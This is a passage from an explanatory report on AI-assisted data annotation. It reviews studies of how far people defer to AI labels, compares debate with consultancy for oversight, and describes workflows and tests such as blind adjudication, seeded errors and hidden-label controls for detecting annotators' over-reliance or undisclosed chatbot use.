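In the COVID-19 results, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. Putting these rates into the earlier formula for overall accuracy gives a rough estimate of how accurate judges would be with a single AI that is right more or less often. Their accuracy with debate stays at 70%, because a debate always has one side arguing for each answer.

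| How often the single AI is right | Always copying it | Hearing it out, as these judges did | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

When the AI is 50% accurate, debate is easily the best of the three approaches. At 70%, they are equal. At 90%, copying is best and debate is worst. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable adviser the same way. They would probably learn to trust it more, which would bring the third column closer to the second. It also assumes that debates between better models would be no easier to judge. Even so, it shows how debate could look like a success or a failure with the same judges, depending on the AI's accuracy.

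Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both versions of consultancy, though with weaker AI models as judges instead of people. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. When the AI chose which answer to defend, as in open consultancy, debate still convinced judges of the wrong answer less often. That advantage doesn't establish that debate gives more accurate labels overall. If the AI chooses correctly nine times out of ten, a method that helps judges catch a few of its mistakes can still be less accurate overall because it casts doubt on the many correct answers. Contrastive explanations had that effect in Si and colleagues' experiment, and the one-turn debates with GPT-3.5 did no better than copying the AI's own answers.

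Access to sources is another reason for the differences. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat answering the question directly on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text. On other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, results were mixed. The experiments with human judges fit this only loosely:

| Experiment | What only the debaters had | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
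|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The story | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Collected web pages | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | No extra material | 58% | 49% |

Final accuracy falls as the debaters' special material becomes less decisive, although the questions, judges and models also changed between experiments. The gap between debate and consultancy shows no such trend. Neither Rahman nor Carro and their colleagues included a group that researched the claims without AI, so their results can't show whether 11 minutes spent on a debate would work better than 11 minutes with a search engine, which is the most important comparison for an annotator who can open the sources.

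The experiments also differ in the length and number of rounds. The first ones, in 2022, used short debates about QuALITY stories without full access to the information, and Carro and colleagues note that these did not make judges more accurate. With only one round, neither AI can answer the other, so the judge has to find the flaws in both arguments without help. In a longer exchange, the AI systems can point out some of those flaws, but this helps only if the judge reads it. The DeepMind annotators may have skipped much of the two long fact-checks they received. None of these experiments varied only the number of rounds, so the best length is unknown.

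By the calculation above, debate should have had the advantage on the uncertain sentences in the DeepMind experiment, where the assistant was right less than 70% of the time. Yet the opposed fact-checks did not measurably help annotators. Debate needs more than an AI too unreliable to copy; the opposed arguments also have to be short enough to read, and each has to address the other.

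## Who decides last when human and AI labels disagree

In a debate, a person chooses between the answers of two AI systems. In most labelling projects the disagreement is between an annotator and an AI, and somebody has to decide which label to keep. How much that decision is worth depends on what the person making it has already seen. A project can arrange the work in four ways:

| Workflow | What people see, and when | Who decides last | Where deference can enter |
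|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | The annotator sees the item with the AI's label and accepts or changes it | The annotator | Before she has formed a view of her own |
| Answering first | The annotator labels the item, then sees the AI's label and may revise hers | The annotator | When she revises, or earlier if she expects the AI to catch her mistakes |
| Separate labels | The annotator and the AI label the item separately, and an adjudicator compares the labels | The adjudicator | When the adjudicator knows which label is the AI's |
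| AI tie-break | Two annotators label the item separately, and an AI chooses between them if they differ | The AI | When the project accepts the AI's choice unchecked, or when an annotator has already consulted the same AI |

When people edit labels that an AI has already assigned, agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, this kind of pre-labelling drew crowdworkers towards GPT-4's themes.

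### Editing GPT-4o's labels at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly evaluation of search technology called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In 2024, part of it tested systems that search a collection of web passages and answer questions with citations. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) examined whether the cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. Annotators trained by NIST labelled each sentence's first citation "full support", "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o also chose one of these labels for each, without giving a reason.

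On 22 topics, the annotators saw only the sentence and the passage, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 pairs. On 14 other topics, they also saw GPT-4o's label, and they matched it on 72.1% of 4,165 pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from about 0.34 to 0.57. According to the longer version of the paper, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), annotators who saw the label still had to read both texts carefully and use the label as a reference.

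Annotators' agreement with GPT-4o rose most when its label was "partial support", from 33% when they labelled from scratch to 59% when they edited its labels. Agreement rose from 66% to 76% for "full support" and from 76% to 84% for "no support". But annotators contradicted GPT-4o outright about as often either way, choosing "no support" where it had chosen "full support" on 5.9% of pairs from scratch and 6.3% when editing. Seeing the label therefore seems to have mattered most for judgement calls, where a suggestion is hardest to refute.

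### Deference or correction

The higher agreement with GPT-4o could mean that annotators deferred to it, or that it caught their mistakes. Annotators did make mistakes. For example, one answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the annotator chose "no support". GPT-4o made different mistakes, sometimes ignoring the end of a sentence or choosing "partial support" for a passage that was only on the same theme.

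Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge relabel 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On the topics without suggestions, the judge chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the annotator's 31%. On the topics with suggestions, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases the judge chose the label that neither had given. Combining these shares with the rates of disagreement gives a rough picture of what editing changed:

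| Disagreements per 100 pairs | From scratch | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose GPT-4o's label | 22.4 | 14.5 |
| Judge chose the annotator's label | 13.6 | 10.3 |
| Judge chose neither | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Total | 44.0 | 27.9 |

Assuming the two sets of topics were equally hard and the judge was right, editing removed about 16 disagreements per 100 pairs. Annotators replaced a wrong label with GPT-4o's right one in about eight of these, a right label with a wrong one in about three, and one wrong label with another in about five. On this estimate, editing corrected more labels than it spoiled, but only about half of the extra agreement came from corrections.

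The estimate is uncertain because the judge relabelled only about 330 disagreements from the first set of topics and 210 from the second. The number of right labels lost could be anything from almost none to about six. The judge may also have been more lenient than the annotators, choosing "full support" for half of these pairs, while the annotators chose "no support" for 47% of them. Some of the disagreement may have been about how strictly to read the guidelines, and GPT-4o also tended to give higher grades than the annotators.

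A better test would randomly assign the same pairs to both ways of working and have the judge relabel some of the pairs on which the annotator and GPT-4o agreed. If annotators deferred, more of those shared labels would be wrong with editing than without it. If GPT-4o mostly caught careless mistakes, editing would produce more shared labels, and they would be about as accurate as those made without it. Relabelling only the disagreements can't directly show which happened, because an annotator who accepts a wrong label turns a disagreement into an agreement.

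### Making people answer first

An annotator who has already chosen a label can compare it with the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave correct answers for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The researchers call the last three designs "cognitive forcing" because they push people to think before accepting an answer.

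| | Right ingredient removed, all meals | Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people working alone. These mistakes were unusually easy to catch, because the AI had missed an ingredient that was visible in the picture. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a short wait.

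Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% with immediate suggestions to 67% with forcing, so although people caught more mistakes, they also rejected more good advice. They also found the forcing designs more complex. The designs mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work, but those people trusted and liked them less.

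The two-stage experiment by Bo and colleagues, with 400 participants, shows how much people can still defer to AI after giving a first answer. The researchers also tried three changes to GPT-4o's advice. One added a sentence reminding people to verify it, another highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. The table gives the results for the LSAT questions, using the two measures of reliance introduced earlier.

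| Form of advice | Followed the AI when it was right (RAIR) | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

With ordinary advice, people switched to the AI's wrong answer more often than not, even though they had just worked out their own. Removing the final answer and highlighting both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. With either change, people also seemed to follow less of the good advice, but those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio of good to bad reliance (p = 0.04), and only on the LSAT questions, not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. A disclaimer is very easy to add, but the evidence for it is weak because there were several comparisons and the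 p-value is so close to the usual limit. A permanent disclaimer may also lose its effect once annotators have seen it hundreds of times.

Under-reliance increased more clearly in the jar task. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, leaving out the final answer raised resistance to bad advice from 15% to 43%, but reduced use of good advice from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first answer. None of the three changes significantly affected final accuracy in either task.

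On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI than after they made the right one, so asking annotators how sure they are would not have caught their mistakes.

Labelling before seeing the AI's answer also takes more time. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected an AI's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 short texts, and then labelled without seeing the AI's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer.

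Seeing AI labels after making their own can prompt people to think of new ideas as well as to copy the AI. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), an annotator labelled the main argument of each of 40 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The annotator then saw the labels from four AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a supporting quotation for each idea. Many of the annotator's revisions introduced an idea that was not in any of the models' labels. However, the study had only one annotator, who was free to choose any label, and someone limited to "accurate" and "inaccurate" could not add a new idea in this way.

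### A senior reviewer with a rule

*WhoSaidIt*, the project on what people's remarks reveal about them, added a reviewer to the answer-first workflow. The researchers, at the language-learning company Duolingo, had too many sentences with unreliable labels to relabel them all. They chose a subset in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the old label on about two-thirds of the sentences. One trained annotator per language relabelled these sentences before seeing any model's answers. A senior expert audited some labels at random and reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and the model. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence for a change.

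Keeping the annotator's label when a case is debatable protects the labels from a reviewer who trusts the AI too much, but it also preserves the annotator's error when the AI is right. A reviewer who applies this rule while reading has to know which label is the annotator's, so the comparison can't be blind. A project could keep it blind by letting the reviewer answer "unclear" and applying the rule afterwards.

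Hiding the labels did not remove every influence of AI. GPT-4o had helped summarise patterns in the old labels, and the experts drew on those summaries when they wrote the guidelines. An annotator who follows the guidelines may therefore be applying GPT-4o's version of a category without seeing its answers. The project did not compare different orders of work, and with one annotator per language it could not measure agreement between annotators. It therefore illustrates the workflow but does not show that it produces better labels.

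### Blind adjudication

An adjudicator who knows which label came from the AI can defer to it, or reject it out of distrust. A blind procedure prevents both:

1. The annotator and the AI label every item separately. The project stores both labels before anyone compares them.
2. The project sends the adjudicator the disagreements and a random sample of the agreed items, shuffled together.
3. The adjudicator labels each item from scratch, with the guidelines and sources the annotator had.
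4. She then sees the two labels as "A" and "B". A random draw for each item decides which comes first. The project removes confidence scores and anything else that could identify the AI. If the labels come with reasons, it puts them into the same format and length, because an AI's prose is often easy to recognise.
5. She chooses A, B, another label or "can't tell". A rule that the project wrote in advance settles the unclear cases.
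6. The project reveals the sources and counts how often each was right, separately for disagreements and agreed items.

When the annotator and the AI agree on an item, A and B are the same, so the adjudicator learns at step 4 that they agreed. Errors on these items should therefore be measured against the label she gave at step 3, before she knew this.

An adjudicator needs to see agreed items too, because one who sees only disagreements will never find the errors that the annotator and the AI share. Suppose both label the same 1,000 items as accurate or inaccurate. The annotator gets 200 wrong, the AI gets 150 wrong, and 80 of these are the same items. They disagree on 190 items. Even if the adjudicator settles all 190 correctly, the 80 shared errors remain, so the final accuracy is 92%.

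A random sample of 100 of the 810 agreed items would contain about ten of those 80 errors. From those ten, the project could estimate that between about 30 and 130 shared errors remained, and then decide whether to check more.

Blind adjudication can't fix labels that weren't made independently. If the annotator had copied all the AI's labels, there would be no disagreements to adjudicate, and all 150 of the AI's errors would be accepted as agreed labels.

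Results from blind comparisons also vary with the task. In the grammar study by Berzak and colleagues, judges who did not know where the labels came from usually preferred the human-made ones. The independent judge at TREC more often agreed with GPT-4o. A project therefore can't assume in advance that either the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

### Letting the AI's consistency decide what people review

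Reviewing every item twice is expensive. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, reduced the work with a form of confidence-based routing. The task was to find sentences in American political speeches that contain a checkable factual claim. GPT-4 considered each sentence in three ways:

- It answered directly.
- It separated fact from opinion step by step, and then answered.
- It argued that the sentence was checkable and that it was not, then judged the two arguments. It judged them twice, in opposite orders, because language models can favour an argument for its position.

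The AI's label stood if all the answers agreed; otherwise, the sentence went to a person. The researchers tested this on 816 sentences that two experts had labelled without seeing GPT-4's answers. The experts then discussed their disagreements to produce the gold labels.

| | GPT-4's answers agreed (48.8% of sentences) | GPT-4's answers differed (51.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 98.5% | 74.6% |
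| Experts' average accuracy | 94.9% | 90.8% |

Using GPT-4's labels for the sentences in the first column and an expert's for the rest would give about 94.5% accuracy. An expert labelling every sentence would reach 92.8% with about twice the work. The comparison uses gold labels from the same two experts, so any mistake they shared counts as correct.

Consistency was a good guide to accuracy partly because GPT-4 had approached each sentence in different ways. When the researchers instead asked it the direct question 11 times, it gave the same answer every time on 58% of sentences, but only about 84% of those answers were correct. The older GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the experts even where its three approaches gave the same answer (90.4% compared with 93.8%).

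GPT-4 labelled roughly 400 sentences consistently, but about six of those labels were wrong. It sometimes read too much into an implied fact or lacked the context to recognise one. Only a random check of the automatically accepted labels would reveal such errors.

### When the AI breaks the tie

When two annotators disagree, having an AI break the tie saves the cost of an adjudicator. If there are only two possible labels, this is the same as a majority vote among the annotators and the AI. If all three are right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the final labels are 78.4% accurate, the same as with three equally accurate people. The AI can't overrule two people who agree, so its mistakes affect the final label only when the annotators disagree.

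The closest evidence on how an AI would use this vote comes from the TREC disagreements, although those were between a person and an AI. Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, relabel the 537 pairs. Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the topics without suggestions and 0.46 on the topics with them, compared with −0.20 and −0.06 with the annotators. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show that GPT-4o was right, because the annotators had disagreed with GPT-4o on every one of these pairs, and any model that labelled similarly would also disagree with them.

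The same resemblance becomes a problem if an annotator has consulted an AI without saying so. Suppose one of two annotators copies all her labels from the model that breaks the ties. If the model answers consistently, its label is always the final one, either because the other annotator agrees with it or because the model breaks the tie by giving the same answer again. Accuracy then falls from 78.4% to 70%, although the records show two human labels for every item.

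## Detecting blind deference in an annotation project

An annotator who copies an AI's labels is hard to identify unless the project knows where the AI is wrong. Projects hire annotators because most of their items have no gold label, and a good AI is rarely wrong. If an AI is right 97% of the time, an annotator who sees 100 of its suggestions will see about three errors, and roughly one annotator in 20 will see none. With three errors, someone who catches them all agrees with the AI 97 times, only three fewer than someone who never checks. Even with gold labels for all 100 items, the project couldn't reliably tell annotators apart, because a person who usually catches half of the AI's errors has a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

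Gold labels contain errors too, and these matter more as AI improves. Suppose an AI and a set of gold labels are each right on 97% of true-or-false items, with independent errors. They disagree on about six items in 100, and the gold label is wrong on half of those. An annotator who sided with the AI on these three would look deferential although she was right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled medical images with AI help. They agreed with a wrong AI in 15.6% of trials according to the images' original labels, and in 7.8% according to an independent radiologist standard, which left out 23 of the 50 images as ambiguous.

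To detect blind deference, projects have to create situations where annotators who copy the AI would choose different labels from those who judge for themselves, or look for signs of copying in how annotators work.

### Hiding the AI's label on some items

The simplest test is an unassisted control sample:

1. Run the AI on every item and store its labels.
2. Hide the suggestion on a random tenth of each annotator's items, scattered through her work.
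3. Compare how often her labels match the AI's on the hidden items and on the others.

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items, with the AI's label hidden on 100 of them. She matches the AI on 95% of the items where she saw its label and on 80% of those where she didn't. Seeing the AI's labels appears to have raised her agreement by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The project loses the AI's help on only a tenth of the work. The test can't show whether the extra agreement came from copying or from suggestions that corrected her mistakes. To find out, the project would need an adjudicator to blindly label a sample of items from both groups.

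A company that makes AI-generated video advertisements compared its reviewers' judgements with and without AI findings. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, in which AI models flag possible defects, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and people accept or reject each finding. On 60 advertisements, the majority of reviewers who saw the AI's findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who worked without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of the two had reviewed the same advertisements with the findings two weeks earlier. That reviewer marked 57% of scenes as wrong with the findings and 19% without them.

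The influence is large, but nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, because these scenes had no gold labels. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of the AI's product flags were right, yet reviewers accepted 75% of such flags in the main round. This looks like over-trust, but the main round probably contained more defective scenes, so a larger share of the flags there would have been right. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

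The results also show that unassisted work can be a poor baseline. The reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements reviewed without the AI's findings but only 12% in the last 20, and the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same reviewer's marks did not decline this way with the findings. Hiding suggestions on scattered items, instead of in one long block, should make fading attention affect both conditions equally. Control reviews took less time here, with a median of 2.9 minutes compared with 4.1 minutes for reviews with the AI's findings.

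### Seeded errors

A seeded error is an AI suggestion that the project has made wrong on purpose. It solves the problem of rare mistakes by adding more of them:

1. Choose items with reliable gold labels and decide which wrong label to suggest for each.
2. Ask a separate group to label these items without AI, and record how often they give that wrong label anyway.
3. Mix the items into ordinary work, with the wrong label in place of the AI's suggestion. If ordinary suggestions come with reasons, these need reasons too.
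4. Compare each annotator's count of wrong labels with the rate in the unassisted group.

Suppose unassisted people give the seeded wrong label 30% of the time, and one annotator gives it on 13 of 20 items. If the suggestions had no effect on her, she would be expected to give it on about six. The chance of exactly *k* wrong labels is

*C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20 − k)*

where *C(20, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 20. Adding up the results for every *k* from 13 to 20 gives 0.0013, or about 0.1%. An unaffected annotator of ordinary ability would therefore reach 13 about once in 800 tests. This is strong evidence that something is different about her, but it doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that she defers.

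She may instead have had harder items. If unassisted people gave the wrong label half the time on the particular 20 she saw, the chance of her giving at least 13 wrong labels would be 13%. Giving everyone the same seeded items or calculating a separate baseline for each item avoids this problem. She may also be less skilled than the people who set the baseline. Someone who gives these wrong labels 45% of the time without AI has a 6% chance of giving at least 13, so the project should check how she does on similar items without suggestions. Even if the suggestions clearly influenced her, she may have read everything and found the wrong answer convincing, which is over-reliance but not blind deference.

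#### Testing many annotators at once

A result that is rare for one annotator is likely to occur at least once in a large workforce. The table shows what happens if a project tests 200 annotators and investigates everyone whose count reaches a given threshold. The last column describes an annotator who copies the suggestion on a random half of the items and otherwise labels like the unassisted group, and so gives the wrong label 65% of the time.

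| Wrong labels needed for an investigation | Chance for one unaffected annotator | Chance of at least one false alarm among 200 unaffected annotators | Chance of catching someone who copies half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 4.8% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 13 of 20 | 0.13% | 23% | 60% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.03% | 5% | 42% |

With a limit of 10, the project would wrongly suspect about 10 of the 200. With a limit of 14, it would probably wrongly suspect no one but would miss most people who copy half the time. Twenty items are too few to avoid both kinds of mistake. A sensible compromise is to use the lower limit only to decide who gets a second set of seeded items, and to act only if the pattern continues.

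#### Plausible and obvious errors

An annotator's score on seeded errors depends heavily on how obvious the errors are. In a study by Beck and colleagues, crowdworkers caught mistyped figures far more often than errors that broke the rules of the task. Organisers who seeded only mistyped figures would therefore overestimate how well their annotators were checking.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark mistakes in German translations, with or without initial marks from a system based on GPT-4. In every 100 passages, the researchers included 12 with a very obvious error that the system had left unmarked, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Translators with AI help marked 71% of these errors, and those without it marked 56%. This is reassuring about attention, but annotators who notice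 such obvious errors may still accept a subtle mistranslation. The assisted translators also finished with more than three times as many marks per passage, so they may have been more willing to mark anything odd.

Wrong scores are harder to recognise than nonsense. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers then showed these experts an AI's scores and reasons, after changing some of the scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. Their ratings of how far they agreed with each score separated altered scores from good ones with an AUC of 0.77. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one good score, the experts would agree less with the altered one about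 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dong and colleagues discarded eight of the 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer, but it probably also made the errors easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes. Wrong AI labels that adjudicators found in earlier batches are the best source of realistic seeded errors.

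#### The effect on the data and on annotators

Seeded errors can end up in the finished dataset, so each seeded item needs a marker that annotators can't see. Before training or testing a model, the project should replace annotators' labels on these items with the gold labels. It should also leave the items out when it calculates agreement between annotators, because people who copied the same seeded error would appear to confirm each other.

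The test also changes how reliable the AI seems. In a batch of 1,000 items, an AI that is right 97% of the time makes about 30 errors, and 20 seeded errors would raise the total to about 50. Zouhar and colleagues found that translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a damaged passage and 73% in the document just after. If many seeded errors make annotators more suspicious, the project will underestimate how much they defer at other times, and they may also reject some of the AI's good suggestions. The test also needs reliable gold labels and an unassisted group. At two minutes an item, 20 seeded errors take each annotator 40 minutes.

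Zouhar and colleagues worked with professional translators on a realistic evaluation task, but neither they nor Dong and colleagues used seeded errors to identify individuals who deferred too much in a working project. These experiments support using seeded errors to measure deference in a group more than to judge one person.

### Opposite suggestions on the same item

A project can measure the AI's influence without knowing the right answers by showing different suggestions for the same item. It randomly divides the annotators into two groups for each item, tells one that the AI's label is "true" and the other that it is "false", and then calculates

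*influence = share answering "true" when the AI says true − share answering "true" when it says false*

If 80% answer "true" in the first case and 45% in the second, the influence is 35 percentage points. It would be 0 for people who ignored the AI or always recognised the right answer, and 100 for people who always copied the AI.

No gold label is necessary because both groups judge the same items, so the truth and difficulty of the claims are the same for both. Only the suggestion differs systematically, so it must explain the 35 points, apart from chance.

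The result doesn't show whether this influence is harmful. Suppose the 80% and 45% come from a single claim, and 78% of people call it true without AI help. If the claim is true, a suggestion of "true" raises accuracy by two points, while a suggestion of "false" lowers it by 33. If the claim is false, a suggestion of "false" raises accuracy from 22% to 55%, while a suggestion of "true" lowers it by two points. Without a gold label, the same answers are consistent with an AI that does mostly harm or mostly good. In actual use, the effect also depends on how often the AI is right.

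The method suits groups better than individuals. A person can't judge the same item twice as if it were new, so an individual's score has to come from different items with randomly chosen suggestions. With 20 suggestions of each kind, the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way. The AI's suggestions are also wrong half the time, which annotators may notice, and the project has to discard many of the labels, so it should use a small, separate batch.

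Beck and colleagues' experiment came close to providing this estimate, because chance decided whether a participant's first three suggestions were right or wrong. But the researchers left those three items out of their performance measures. The experiments with translators and teachers don't provide the estimate either, because they did not compare opposite suggestions for the same item. None of these studies tested opposite suggestions in the field.

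### Answers before and after the AI's label appears

Annotation projects can also use the two-stage design from experiments. The software locks an annotator's first answer, then shows the AI's label and lets the annotator revise. The project then reviews the items where the first answer and the AI's label differed. An annotator who always switches to the AI's label is probably deferring. If the items have gold labels, the project can use RAIR and RSR to separate useful switches from harmful ones.

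*RITE* (2026) used this procedure to check an AI's judgements of whether other AI systems had solved e-commerce tasks. The software locked annotators' answers before revealing the AI's labels and reasons. Before the reveal, the majority of annotators disagreed with the AI on 24 of 100 cases, nearly always because they thought a task was solved and the AI did not. After the reveal, participants agreed with 84% of the AI's judgements. Some seem to have changed their minds, although the 24 disagreements are based on majority labels and the 84% may be based on individual answers. The study aimed to validate the AI's labels, so it doesn't show whether the procedure can identify annotators who defer to the AI.

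Dong and colleagues collected experts' first answers and also seeded errors by altering some of the AI's scores, which together show more than either method alone. The first answers identify mistakes the experts made before seeing an altered score, and any later move towards that score shows the AI's influence. On unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's feedback. But the adjudicator who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, so some of this improvement may reflect agreement with the AI.

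This method takes longer, changes how carefully people work, and can't detect an annotator who consulted a different AI before giving her first answer. If the AI is accurate and the annotator competent, they will rarely disagree, so it may take hundreds of items to see a pattern.

### Time, edits and opened sources

Annotation software can record how long each item stays open, what the annotator changes and which sources she opens. These records are easy to collect and don't require planting false AI suggestions. A project can compare annotators on the same items and look for someone who is consistently unusual, such as one who never opens a source on items where nearly everyone else does.

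Speed alone is a weak sign of blind deference. An expert may recognise the right answer at once, and a slow annotator may read every word and then accept the AI's label because she is unsure. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers spent on average 54 seconds on items with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on items with right ones, and Si and colleagues had found similarly close times for right and wrong explanations. The crowdworkers' total time had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After Beck and colleagues allowed for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

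A lack of edits is equally ambiguous when the AI is good. Someone who recognises every error made by a 97% accurate AI still has about a 22% chance of finding nothing to change in 50 items. Changes in editing over time may be more useful. Zouhar and colleagues found that translators kept, removed and added about as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning. They took this as evidence that people had not learned to defer during the task, though the translators could have deferred to the same extent throughout.

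Opening a source doesn't prove that anyone read it, and annotators who know the software counts clicks can click without reading. Agarwaal and colleagues' software requires reviewers to play nearly all of an advertisement and vote on every AI finding before they can submit. This gives them the chance to check, but they can still approve each finding without thinking. The studies by Beck and colleagues and by Zouhar and colleagues compared records across groups and did not test whether the records could be used to identify individuals who defer.

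Ordinary attention checks, which ask an annotator to choose a particular option or answer an easy question, are a weak test for blind deference because people can pass them and still defer to the AI on difficult items. In the MIT experiment on suggested themes, people's labels moved strongly towards the AI's, but scores on easy test questions did not change measurably.

### Written reasons

A project can also ask annotators to justify their labels in a sentence or two on a random sample of items. The annotator should name the evidence that decided the label and, if she agreed with the AI, say what she checked. A reviewer who doesn't know the AI's label judges whether this justification supports the annotator's label, then compares it with the AI's explanation to see whether the annotator added anything.

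If an annotator's reason for labelling the strawberry sentence were "the AI found a good source", that would suggest deference. "One source gives 58.8 mg per 100 g but another gives 5 to 50, so I checked a food database" describes a check that the reviewer can repeat. However, repeating the AI's point isn't proof of copying, because two people who read the same passage may give the same reason independently. An annotator can also choose the label first and justify it afterwards.

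Reading these answers takes a lot of time, and a chatbot can write convincing ones in seconds. Si and Recchia and their colleagues collected written reasons in their experiments to understand how people decided, but did not test whether a reviewer could use them to identify annotators who defer. A project that adopts this method should first try it on people whose use of the AI is already known, for example from seeded errors.

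### Annotators who consult their own chatbot

All these methods assume that the project knows what help its annotators have. Some use chatbots without saying so, which can turn an unassisted control group into an assisted one. Estimates of how common this is vary enormously:

| Study | Workers and task | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summarising text | 33–46% of workers |
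| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | Mechanical Turk, short survey | 83.7% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | Prolific, same survey | 8% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues, data from 2022 to 2026 | Prolific, many kinds of study | 1% of submissions |

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, combined typing records with a program trained to recognise AI-written text. Their task suited chatbots unusually well. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked mainly for people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text. Each of their groups in the table had only about 50 people. Four in ten of those on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small paid tasks, had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The 83.7% is therefore a poor guide to crowdworkers in general.

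The 1% figure comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 volunteers with 712,930 submissions on Prolific, so they observed ChatGPT use directly instead of inferring it. About 68% of the volunteers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the volunteers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. The rate across Prolific could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

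About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers, which may be the most relevant finding for labelling. Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended text, and the signs that researchers look for are also mostly in the writing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers who had noticed AI use among their workers most often mentioned an AI-like style (63.6%) and overly fluent or generic answers (43.2%), neither of which can be seen when a worker only clicks "true".

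Copying and pasting is a better clue for written answers than for labels, since an annotator can show a chatbot a screenshot and then click the option it recommends. The suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, so looking for fast responses would not have exposed them either. The difference in time was not statistically significant. Of the suspected users, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though current chatbots got it right. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

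#### Comparing annotators with each other and with a chatbot

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method for multiple-choice labels that needs neither gold labels nor records of typing. The project labels the items with a chatbot itself, and groups together those that received the same chatbot label. Within each group it calculates, in simplified form,

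*score = agreement with other annotators on the same item − agreement with them across different items*

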